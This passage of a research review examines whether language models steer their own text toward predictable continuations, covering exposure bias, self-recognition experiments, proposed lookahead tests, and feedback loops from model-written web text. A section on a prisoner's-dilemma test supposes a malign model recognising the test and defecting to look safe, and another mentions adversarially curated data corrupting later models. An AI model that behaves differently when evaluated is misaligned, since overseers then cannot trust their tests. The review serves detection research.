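To measure exposure bias, researchers have to separate the errors a model makes because of its own earlier text from those it would make anyway. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure called excess accumulated error. It adds up a student model's extra log loss, compared with a teacher model, over text the student wrote, then subtracts the total expected without exposure bias. If the totals were 13 and 10 nats, the excess would be 3 nats, or 30% of the expected total. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites earlier research that links exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation, and other research that questions how large the effect is in open-ended writing.

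Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested it with simple addition. The prompt gave the model a dictionary that assigned each word a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and added its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even when the previous total was wrong, so an old error was not counted twice. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

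The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and chose what share would be wrong. Even when every past answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost almost no accuracy over a long correct history, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate.

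Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from predicting the most likely continuation. A record full of wrong sums is evidence that whoever wrote it is bad at arithmetic, so a good predictor should expect more wrong sums. This would explain why using larger models didn't help. The model also wouldn't need to recognise the mistakes as its own, and in this experiment it hadn't made them.

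By contrast, when Qwen3 reasoning models worked through each turn in a "thinking" passage before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning had taught these models to think this way, and it may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. But the program also removed earlier thinking passages from the context, and the new ones didn't refer back to previous answers, so the models may have ignored the bad history rather than corrected it. Deleting the history also helped models that didn't use thinking, while asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

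Models can still work accurately for long stretches. When Sinha and colleagues put all the additions into one turn, GPT-5 could do 2,176 of them and get the final total right at least 80% of the time. If errors were independent and never corrected, this would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition. Compounding errors limit how many steps a model can complete accurately, but that number is much larger when the error rate is small.

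All of this is drift, because a wrong sum affects what the model writes next without benefiting the model or giving it control over the direction of the text.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

A second problem would remain even if the model had learned its training distribution perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The training data record an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box.

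A model trained on these records correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always gets the prize. The model then plays the game itself, without knowing where the prize is. It samples an action from its predictions and opens box 1. In the training data, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, even though the true probability is still one half.

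The error lies in which evidence the model counts. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the action and o what the player then sees. After watching an expert, the right update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor is there because the expert's choice reveals what the expert knows. A player who chose at random should leave it out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

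The notation do(a) marks an action that the player imposed rather than observed. The player can learn from the results of its own guesses, but not from the fact that it made them.

Results don't always correct the mistake. In a second example, a player faces five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the training data knows which is best and picks it 60% of the time, choosing each of the others 10%. Suppose the model happens to pick machine 3 and wins nothing. The probabilities follow from the two formulas.

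| Probability that machine 3 is the best | Model treats its choice as evidence | Model treats its choice as a guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before choosing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing it | 60% | 20% |
| After it pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

Machine 3 failed, yet the model in the middle column is more confident in it than before. Choosing machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by six, and the failure divides them by only three, so each losing pull doubles them. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each method. Two of the three models that treated their choices as evidence settled on a bad machine, and one of them pulled machine 3 on 19 of its 20 turns and got five payouts. All three models that treated their choices as guesses ended up mostly choosing the best machine.

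Doctors usually write "the scan showed a fracture" after looking at the scan. A language model that has no scan may still write the sentence because it is a plausible next line, and then recommend treatment as if someone had seen the fracture. If the model's probabilities are exact, its invented case notes will have the same distribution as real ones, so the invention is a problem only when the notes have to describe an actual patient.

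Ortega and colleagues note that more data and a larger network therefore don't remove the problem. The problem becomes small when the context already contains what the expert knew, for instance if the prompt includes the scan report. Otherwise, to avoid it, the model would have to treat its own words differently from everyone else's. The model never learns to do this in pretraining, because under teacher forcing every word in the context came from the author of the text.

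Treating its own guess as evidence gives the model no incentive to steer, because it picked the guess for its likelihood and not for its effects, but the result does resemble steering. The model's uncertainty about the prize's location is 0.69 nats before it opens a box and zero afterwards. A model already disposed to produce predictable text could exploit this by making confident assertions early and then elaborating on them, as long as it was writing alone. If another writer took over once the box was open and revealed a frog, the model's loss on that text would be very high.

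### Do base models notice their own writing?

In 2023, researchers discussing myopia in language models claimed that larger base models often come to write as if they were aware of being language models. They suggested exposure bias as the cause, since a model could detect its output drifting away from human writing and infer that a machine was writing. One participant doubted that a model would do this without a prompt telling it what it was, and asked for examples. A supporter said they had seen the same behaviour in a larger model but weren't allowed to share the outputs. Another critic argued that training would penalise a model for saying it was a language model unless the training data contained such statements. The discussion didn't produce a reproducible test.

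That last objection is weaker now that the web is full of chatbot transcripts. If a passage reads as machine-written, a good predictor should predict phrases such as "as an AI language model". This is an inference about the passage's author, like expecting a pirate to say "ahoy", and the model could make it without representing the author as itself. The interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* adds anecdotal support for the claim. Evans recalls that Claude 3 Opus guessed it might be in a study of self-awareness, and says his team found the results from GPT-4's base model more surprising.

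Controlled tests usually ask a model whether it wrote a given text, and their results are easy to misread. *Know Thyself?* (2025), which argues that models cannot recognize their own writing, drew equal numbers of texts from ten models, so a model that always denied authorship would have scored 90%. When a test offers two texts, a model can do well by claiming the better one. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that choosing by quality explained part of the apparent success, and also analyzed cases where it should help less.

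The best-supported finding is a difference between base and chat models in recognizing their own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, found that Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, could reliably tell its own writing from that of humans, while the base version could not. But a base model might just be bad at answering questions about authorship, so a fair comparison needs a test that doesn't rely on such questions.

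### Recognition without asking

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts. They then had each model read all the answers and measured its entropy, or how uncertain it was about the next token. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The text was fixed in advance, so the models can't have lowered their entropy by choosing easier words.

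The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at around 70 billion. The researchers also tested published checkpoints from each stage of training of OLMo 3, an open model. The base model was no less uncertain about its own text than about other models' text. A gap appeared after training on example responses, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Preference training extended the gap to other positions, and reinforcement learning widened it. Neither the training on example responses nor the preference training used text the model had just written, so a model can acquire this kind of recognition without on-policy training.

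Lower entropy is weak evidence, though, that a model recognizes its own text in the everyday sense. That text consists of words the model gave high probability, and G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising words reduce uncertainty about what follows, even in a base model. At low temperatures, a base model's text therefore becomes more predictable as it goes on. Comparing several models shows that no single model's answers were easier for all of them to predict, but a model could still be more certain about text in its own style without representing itself as the author.

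A follow-up study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), supports that reading. G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own ordinary summaries and almost zero for human ones. But it gave about as high a probability for a base model's summaries as for its own ordinary ones, and only 0.05 for a summary it had written in the role of a pirate. It was recognising the voice of the Assistant character, not the output of a particular network.

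Another of G. and Lindsey's experiments comes closer to what Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires. They asked the same Llama model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but forced its answer to begin "Haggis is". When they asked whether someone else had supplied the opening, the model usually detected it, putting the probability between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. They then replaced the model's stored activations for the question with those from a prompt that asked for haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model was apparently comparing the answer with a topic it had already chosen. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models check what they wrote against their earlier intentions.

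Recognizing its own output could help a model steer, though it wouldn't give the model a reason to. Model B, the hypothetical predictor that steers only when it generates, has to detect when its words will become its own input. In the experiments, larger chat models had this ability and base models showed little sign of it, which is mildly reassuring about pretraining. However, the models tested were much less capable than frontier models, and the prompts were much simpler than the mixture of files, search results and model-written text that an AI agent reads.

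To steer its future context, a model would also need information about how its words affect what follows. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for this information in a small chat model, Llama 3.2 3B. They stopped its reasoning at each token, sampled many continuations and counted the final answers. In one problem about the price of a book, the word "loss" shifted the likely answer from the correct 3% profit to a 3% loss.

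They then tried to predict the distribution of final answers from the model's activations partway through the text. The predictions had a KL divergence of 0.11 from the sampled distribution, compared with 0.19 when they used the activations of a different model reading the same text. The model's activations therefore seem to contain information about its own likely answer that isn't in the words so far. The test covered only ten questions, and it didn't examine how the outcome would differ for each possible next word, which a model would need to compare to choose words for their effects. Anticipating the end of a text also helps with ordinary prediction, so a model could have this information without using it to steer.

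## Have tests caught pretrained models steering their own text?

No published test seems to have found a base model steering its own text, but researchers have run few tests, and those could easily have missed it. A test would have to show that the model makes a token more likely than the data warrant because the text after it is easier to predict. It would also have to rule out imitation, since human authors avoid some words because of what would have to follow.

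Pretraining encourages models to think ahead, so evidence that a model does this doesn't show that it steers its own text. A commenter on Murphy and Kinniment's 2022 tests found that GPT-3 preferred "a" to "an" when a description fitted a tiger, but was split 55 to 45 when it fitted an orangutan, perhaps because many writers are unsure which is right. If text about tigers were easier to predict, a model that steered towards predictable text would lean towards "a" even when the description fitted an orangutan.

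### Toxic text behind neutral letters

Murphy and Kinniment tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt contained two options, labelled A and B, and an instruction to choose between them with equal probability. One option was harmless and the other was toxic or false. Each prompt ended with "Answer:", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They made over 1,000 prompts by combining about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates.

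Three of the four InstructGPT models tended to give the letter of the toxic option less probability than the other letter. The base GPT-3 models gave each letter about 50% on average, and so did the InstructGPT models on control prompts. The prompts reused the same few options, so Murphy and Kinniment warned that their error bars were probably too narrow.

The researchers had chosen neutral letters to reveal lookahead. Because "A" is not offensive, they first thought a model would avoid it only if it anticipated the toxic sentence it would then have to write. They later realised that "A" also appeared beside that sentence in the prompt, so a model that had learned to avoid anything associated with toxic text could avoid "A" without considering what came next.

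Their follow-up used coin flips. Some prompts required the model to give a letter and the whole sentence that went with it, while in others the letter alone was a reasonable answer. The toxic sentence is next to its letter in both cases, but only the first kind of prompt requires the model to write it out. If the model avoided that letter more strongly in the first kind, that would be evidence of lookahead. The experiment was under way in 2022, but no results seem to have appeared by late 2026. The rare-symbol test, which Murphy and Kinniment only suggested, also seems to have no results. It would have required searching a huge training set for suitable symbols, and OpenAI had not released the one used for GPT-3.

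A positive result on InstructGPT would still have been open to dispute. A commenter imagined fine-tuning a model to imitate a second model whose prompt describes an AI that never says anything offensive. The imitator would also avoid letters that lead to toxic text, but it would have learned to do so by copying. The commenter thought we should call both the imitator's and InstructGPT's behaviour myopic, or neither. Murphy replied that the training mattered, and that he knew of no plausible myopic algorithm that would produce the bias after reinforcement learning on whole conversations. That is a reasonable guess about the cause, but the bias would look the same after either kind of training.

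The test has a different weakness for the base models. Steering towards easy text doesn't particularly require avoiding toxic text, and both sentences were already in the prompt, so a predictor could copy either one with almost no loss. We would therefore expect a result near 50% whether or not base GPT-3 steered.

The coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues has the same limitation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result that led to a pleasant task, and its base model did not. They offer several explanations for the fine-tuned model's bias. The network itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict stories that go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything it writes. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a similar bias in most of the fine-tuned cases it covered, and argues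 against another explanation, that fine-tuning taught the models what users are like. Safety training contains many harmful requests paired with refusals, so a model that learned about users from it should expect more harmful requests, but the bias goes the other way. All these explanations concern what the text is about rather than how easy it is to predict.

### A prisoner's dilemma for language models

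Krueger's proposed test would adapt the game from his 2020 experiments, in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward now and raises it in the next round. He designed the original to evaluate learning algorithms, so the main difficulty is giving a finished language model the goal. A prompt could explain the rewards, but the result might depend on the wording, and a failure would be hard to interpret. Krueger thought it would be simpler to fine-tune the model on the game with reinforcement learning that gives no weight to future rewards. A consequence-blind model should learn to defect. If the tested model learned to cooperate instead, he would consider that fairly strong evidence that it was malign and would advise against deploying it until someone had investigated.

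That conclusion needs a control, because one of the 2020 experiments produced cooperation without pretraining. Researchers could fine-tune the same network from random weights, using many seeds, and check whether the pretrained version cooperates more often.

Even then, the model might cooperate because people in its training data do. Krueger acknowledged this and said that failures imitation didn't explain would particularly concern him. A reader called the problem a central obstacle, since we can't yet tell a model's own behaviour from that of an agent it is simulating, and suggested looking for behaviour that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. Another suggestion was to move the test far from the training data, for example by using an invented language. This would make imitation harder, but a model that could play in that language might still recognise a familiar dilemma.

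A malign model might also recognise the test and defect to look safe, especially as the 2020 paper is probably in its training data. Krueger hoped to catch such a model before it could do this, and thought a more complex environment might disguise the test better. But a more realistic environment would give the model more human behaviour to imitate. No results from this test seem to have appeared either. The test would show only whether a model responds to future rewards, not whether it prefers predictable text.

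### Base models become less certain as they write

If base models steered strongly towards easily predicted text, their entropy should fall as they write. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, though their aim was to find out why long generated texts deteriorate. They call a model *entropy calibrated* if its entropy on its own text equals its log loss on human text.

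The researchers tested 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued the text. For stories and solutions, the model also received the writing prompt or the problem. The researchers used 5,000 examples per dataset and limited each text to 1,024 tokens.

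The models' log loss per token on human text stayed roughly level or fell slightly with position. Entropy on their own text rose, and the gap between the two grew as the text got longer. Models that steered towards easy text would be expected to show the opposite pattern.

Cao and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model of rare tokens. Human language contains a great many words and ideas that a model has seen only once in training. The model must give them some probability, so it occasionally writes one. It doesn't know how to continue from there, and its text derails into something much less predictable. If the chance of derailing is *q* per token and derailed text has *C* nats more entropy, the average entropy after *t* tokens is approximately

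H₀ + q × t × C

where H₀ is the starting entropy and q × t is small. For example, suppose one token in 5,000 derails the text and derailed text has 4 extra nats per token. By token 500, about 10% of texts have derailed and the average entropy is up by about 0.4 nats, although the other 90% are as predictable as before.

Training on more data reduces *q*, but sometimes very slowly. In many kinds of text, the frequency of the *i*th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/iᵅ. The simple model then predicts that *q* is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. If α is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly reduces *q*, because new rare words keep turning up. Cao and colleagues compared this prediction with how the gap between entropy and log loss changed with model size, assuming that data and model size grow together.

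| Text | α | Predicted power | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Cutting the gap to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data with a power of −0.10, and about a thousand times as much with −0.33. The predictions are roughly right, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

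Instruction tuning usually lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text, and the largest tuned models had entropy that was too low. Llama 3 was an exception, perhaps because of a problem with its tokenizer settings. Steering towards easy text would produce low entropy, but low entropy doesn't prove steering. Lowering the temperature, which only sharpens the probabilities at each step, also lowered entropy and raised log loss.

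### Could weak steering be hidden in these results?

Average entropy can rise even when a model is steering, because the average combines everything that affects entropy. If derailing adds 0.5 nats by the end of a text and steering removes 0.1, researchers see a rise of 0.4. To detect the steering, they would need to know how much entropy would have risen without it. A model that steers only in unusual contexts would be even harder to notice.

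Some generated texts were very predictable. One by Qwen2.5-14B continued a numbered list of tropical storms, with an entropy of 0.55 nats per token. Another reproduced an encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*, at 0.07 nats. But people write lists too, and a model that has memorised an article will predict the rest of it with little uncertainty. These texts would be evidence of steering only if the model started such passages more often than human authors do in the same contexts, which average entropy doesn't measure. Still, the results are strong evidence against a general tendency to steer towards easy text in these models, at least over a thousand tokens.

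Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, appear to contradict even this. They measure the *branching factor*, which is *e* raised to the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens. For example, the four-word distribution for "So long and thanks for", with an entropy of 1.21 nats, has a branching factor of about 3.4. In most of their experiments, the branching factor fell as models wrote, including in base models and even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

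The difference probably arises because they used *top-p sampling* with a threshold of 0.9, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and discards the rest. This removes most of the rare tokens that make later text harder to predict. Suppose a common word has a probability of 0.92 and leads to text with 2 nats per token, while various rare words share the other 0.08 and lead to text with 5 nats. Ordinary sampling gives an average of 2.24 nats afterwards. Top-p sampling always picks the common word, so the average is 2. The later text is easier to predict, although neither the model nor the sampling rule used its predictability to choose the word.

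Yang and colleagues also replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell as the model continued. They conclude that continuing its own text makes a model more certain, whether or not it has been fine-tuned. But a predictor that doesn't steer should also become more certain as sensible text follows the random tokens. Replacing the beginning with human writing of the same length would be a better test of steering.

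Another of their experiments counts against steering. They had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers, but whenever its best guess had a low probability, a smaller instruction-tuned model supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the answer, and after them the base model's branching factor dropped quickly. Openings such as "Sure" can have this effect. So the base model could have made its later text much more predictable by choosing such words itself, but it usually did not when it wrote alone.

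Some models have crude control over their own uncertainty. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* asked open models to choose between two options with no right answer, and to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several changed their entropy in the requested direction. The researchers also found a direction in the models' activations that changed entropy without the instruction. This control applied to the current choice, not to later text, and the models used it because they were instructed to.

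### Why repetition isn't evidence of steering

Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, which makes their text very predictable. This often happens under *greedy decoding*, where the program always picks the most probable token. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, explain why the most probable text can be unlike ordinary text. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most likely sequence of 20 flips is all heads. But that sequence comes up less than once in a thousand tries, while 13, 14 or 15 heads come up more than half the time. Someone who predicts the most likely result of each flip will write "heads" 20 times, even if they aren't trying to make the sequence predictable.

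*Beam search* involves lookahead. The program keeps several partial texts and looks for one with a high total probability, so it may accept an unlikely word if more likely words follow. This lookahead comes from the program and doesn't change the model's probabilities. A commenter on the 2022 tests used beam search to question whether steering within a sentence matters at all. The commenter wrote that beam search would remove most of a model's short-sightedness within a sentence, but that it is hard to believe this would make much difference to alignment.

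Ahmed and Singh add a different kind of lookahead. Their method multiplies each token's probability by e^(−αH) and rescales the results to sum to 1. H is the entropy the model expects over the next several tokens, and α is a setting unrelated to the word-frequency exponent above. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and H is 2 nats for the first and 4 for the second, an α of 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 0.73.

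This is explicit steering, but it doesn't have to make the model a worse predictor. Ahmed and Singh choose the α that gives the lowest log loss on reference text. Cao and colleagues prove that a related adjustment can remove the excess entropy without raising log loss, though it would be impractical to run. In the rare-symbol example, favouring easy text increased the loss because the model's probabilities started out correct. Real models give too much probability to words that derail their text. High entropy after a word is a sign of this error, so making that word less likely corrects it.

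A base model may assign higher probability to words with predictable continuations because it has correctly learned that people rarely write the alternatives, so this pattern alone doesn't establish steering. A good test therefore needs text whose true probabilities the researchers know.

### A test with planted text

Researchers could get such text by planting it in the training data of a new base model. They would invent 400 trigger words and insert each one 1,000 times at random points in ordinary documents. A coin flip decides which of two invented marker words follows the trigger. Fifty words then follow the marker, all from the same list of twenty common words, so the two kinds of passage look alike. After one marker, the sequence is fixed for each trigger, so the model can memorise it. After the other, the words are drawn at random, and the model's loss is about 3 nats per word. The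 markers swap roles for half of the triggers, to control for any bias toward one marker.

The correct probability for each marker is 0.5 in every context. Raising the easy marker's probability to 0.6 would add 0.02 nats to the average loss when the coin determines what comes next. If the model were writing the passage itself, the same change would lower the loss on the words that follow by about 15 nats. Even a slight weight on later losses would therefore strongly favor the change.

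After training, the researchers would append each trigger to new human-written text and to text the model had generated at temperature 1 without truncation. They would then measure the probabilities the model assigns to the two markers.

| | Easy marker after human text | Easy marker after the model's own text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure predictor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model that always steers | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
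| Model that steers only when it generates | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

The comparison between columns matters most, because a quirk of training that might help a model learn the easy marker slightly better should affect both columns. Imitation is also an unlikely explanation, because the coin flips leave no author's preference for easy passages for the model to copy. If the probabilities varied between triggers with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 400 triggers would have a standard error of 0.005, so the test could detect a shift from 0.50 to 0.52.

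The researchers should also check that the test can detect steering. They could have a copy of the model write after the triggers and use reinforcement learning to reward it for low total loss, as scored by the frozen original. This would reward the copy for choosing tokens that make later text easier to predict, so it should come to prefer the easy markers. Testing the copy at intervals during this training would show the weakest tendency the test can detect.

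If the original model stayed at 0.5, that would be good evidence that models of its size don't steer towards predictable text. Larger models would need their own tests, since they may be better at recognising their own writing. The test also wouldn't detect a model that steered for some other purpose, because which fifty words came next would make no difference to that purpose.

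## What happens when model-written text enters the training data?

The argument from teacher forcing assumes that nothing the model does can affect its training text. This was a safe assumption when people wrote nearly everything on the web. Developers now train on web text that includes a lot of machine writing, some of it by earlier versions of the models they are training.

### Whose text is it?

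Training treats a passage written by another company's model just as it would treat a human-written one. The passage existed before the run began, so there is still no credit path.

The same is true if the model's predecessor wrote the passage, because training changes only the new model. But the text now depends on how such models behave, since it records what a very similar network wrote and sometimes what happened as a result. A capable model might predict it partly by working out what it would have written itself.

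If the training text comes from the model being trained, the distribution of texts changes as the weights change. But if a developer samples text from the model and trains it on all of that text by teacher forcing, the average update to the weights is zero, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples. The model drifts at random. Keeping only the best samples moves it in a consistent direction, and some kinds of fine-tuning work this way.

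### How much of the web do models write?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share of web pages containing text that a model had written or edited. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when models wrote very little. They estimated that the share had reached about 24% by August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

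| Pages in August 2026 | Share with model-written or model-edited text |
| --- | --- |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important incoming links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important incoming links | 27.5% |

These figures include pages that a model only edited, so they don't measure the share of words that models wrote. They also don't measure the share in any training set, because developers filter the archive and weight some sources more heavily. A developer who favours universities and well-known publishers will collect less machine writing than one who takes everything. Companies don't seem to have published the share of model-written text in their current models' training data.

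Some developers and researchers also add model-written text on purpose. For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers had other models write millions of documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the training tokens.

### Readers choose what the next model learns from

People post the good answers a model writes for them and throw away the bad ones, so they select which text reaches the next model.

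Suppose a model begins 1% of its answers with a certain phrase. Users publish 60% of the answers that begin this way and 30% of the others. If the next model trains only on published answers, it will begin 2% of its answers with the phrase. Each round doubles the odds that an answer begins with the phrase, from 1 to 99 at the start to 32 to 99 after five rounds (24% of answers) and 1,024 to 99 after ten (91%).

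Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the general rule. In their setting, users pick a favourite from several candidates, and r(x) measures how much they like candidate x. When the number of candidates is very large and the new model learns the chosen texts perfectly,

new P(x) = old P(x) × eʳ⁽ˣ⁾ / E[eʳ]

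where E[eʳ] is the average over everything the old model writes. In the example, eʳ is 2 for answers with the phrase and 1 for the rest. Selection is weaker when users see fewer candidates. If they see four, as on the image generator Midjourney, and are twice as likely to pick a given candidate if it has the trait, a trait that starts at 1% reaches about 10% after five rounds and 56% after ten.

Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the same formula that describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns to score well on a measure of human preferences but is penalized for moving away from its starting point. Each extra round of retraining has the same effect as weakening that penalty, even though each generation is trained only to predict existing text, without any reinforcement learning.

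We can see how steering might enter by working out what the rule does to a single token:

new P(xₜ | cₜ) = old P(xₜ | cₜ) × E[eʳ | cₜ, xₜ] / E[eʳ | cₜ]

The average in the numerator covers everything the old model might write after xₜ, so a token becomes more likely if the texts that follow it tend to please readers. Because readers accept or reject whole texts, an early token gets credit for the tokens that come after it. It never gets this credit within a training run, though a developer's choice among checkpoints can have a similar effect.

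This selection will make openings that lead to predictable text more common if readers prefer smooth, formulaic answers, and rarer if they prefer surprises. Either way, the new model is still a good predictor, because published answers do begin with the favoured phrase more often. If the context makes clear that a person is writing, the model should still use the phrase only as often as people do.

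Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 pictures, and a simulated user kept 2,500 of them for retraining. When the user preferred aeroplanes, the model produced little else after ten rounds. In another run, the user preferred any picture that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever its class. Some classes still grew at the expense of others because they were easier to classify. This run is the closer analogy to steering, since a preference for easily classified pictures changed what the model generated.

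### How much human text prevents this?

Mixing in two real pictures for every filtered one kept the classes roughly equal. The average score still rose for a while before levelling off.

The phrase example shows why the proportion matters. Suppose people use the phrase 1% of the time, and a share s of each new training set consists of selected text from the previous model, with human text making up the rest. If the phrase's current frequency is p, its next frequency is

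(1 − s) × 0.01 + s × 2p / (1 + p)

and repeated training takes it to the following levels.

| Share of selected model text | Long-run frequency of the phrase |
| --- | --- |
| 24% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 75% | 51% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% |

While the phrase is rare, selection doubles its frequency in the model-written part, and human text then dilutes it. The phrase therefore spreads only if model text makes up more than half of the data. A stronger preference lowers this threshold, so a trait that readers kept ten times as often could spread once model text exceeded 10% of the data.

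Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar limit. When text selected from K candidates is mixed with reference text at a ratio of λ to 1, the model's KL divergence from the reference data never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)), if λ is less than 1/(K − 1). With four candidates, this guarantee requires selected text to make up less than a quarter of the mixture. A model may still stay close to the human data when the share is well above that.

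The calculation also assumes that readers' tastes stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let exposure to the model's output change what users like. With no outside data, whichever kind of output has an early advantage eventually dominates, so the outcome depends on the starting point. With enough reference data, the system converges to the same outcome wherever it starts. Someone might also choose the published samples to corrupt the next model. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend against this.

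### Model collapse

Repeated training on model-written text can lose information even if nobody selects the text. Suppose a phrase appears in one text in a thousand, and the next model learns from a thousand texts by its predecessor. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a model that copied frequencies would then never use it. In other samples the phrase appears two or three times, so its average frequency doesn't change. But later models can't recover a lost phrase, so rare material disappears over many generations.

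Researchers call this kind of decline *model collapse*. Random loss causes it, and no generation of models gains anything from it. But it can make text more predictable, so someone who measured only entropy might mistake it for steering.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a sequence of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, and each new model started from scratch. When each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, its loss on the original kind of story rose with each generation. When each model learned from the originals plus every later batch, its loss stayed level or fell. The extra data explained only part of the difference, since models given equally many stories from their predecessor alone still got worse,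 but more slowly.

The same paper explains the difference with a simpler system, in which each model fits a linear relationship to noisy data from the previous model. If new data replace old, every generation adds as much error as the first, so the error after a hundred generations is a hundred times the original. If new data still replace old but the synthetic set grows each generation, the added errors shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total is about five times the original after a hundred generations and keeps increasing. If all the old data stay in the set, the added errors shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the original.

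Real training sets do tend to accumulate data, which is one reason Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider the more catastrophic predictions unrealistic. They read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which contradict each other. For example, one well-known experiment repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its own output. Its perplexity on real text (*e* raised to the average log loss) rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This is a collapse under a definition that counts any lasting increase, but not under one that requires the loss to grow without limit. Later generations tended to produce text to which the original model would have assigned high probability, though they also produced some it would never have generated. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the disappearance of rare material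 a serious threat.

Accumulation doesn't prevent all harm from synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. A survey, *Context Collapse* (2026), cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that a small fixed share is not enough. These results are compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' findings, because a model's error can stop falling yet remain within a limit.

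### Forecasts that make themselves true

Model-written text can also change the events that later text describes. Suppose a model publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors leave their money where it is and the bank fails 10% of the time. If the forecast is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw, and the bank fails 99% of the time. The model has two answers that would be correct once people had read them, 10% and 99%. Their expected log losses are

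−(0.10 × ln 0.10 + 0.90 × ln 0.90) = 0.325 nats

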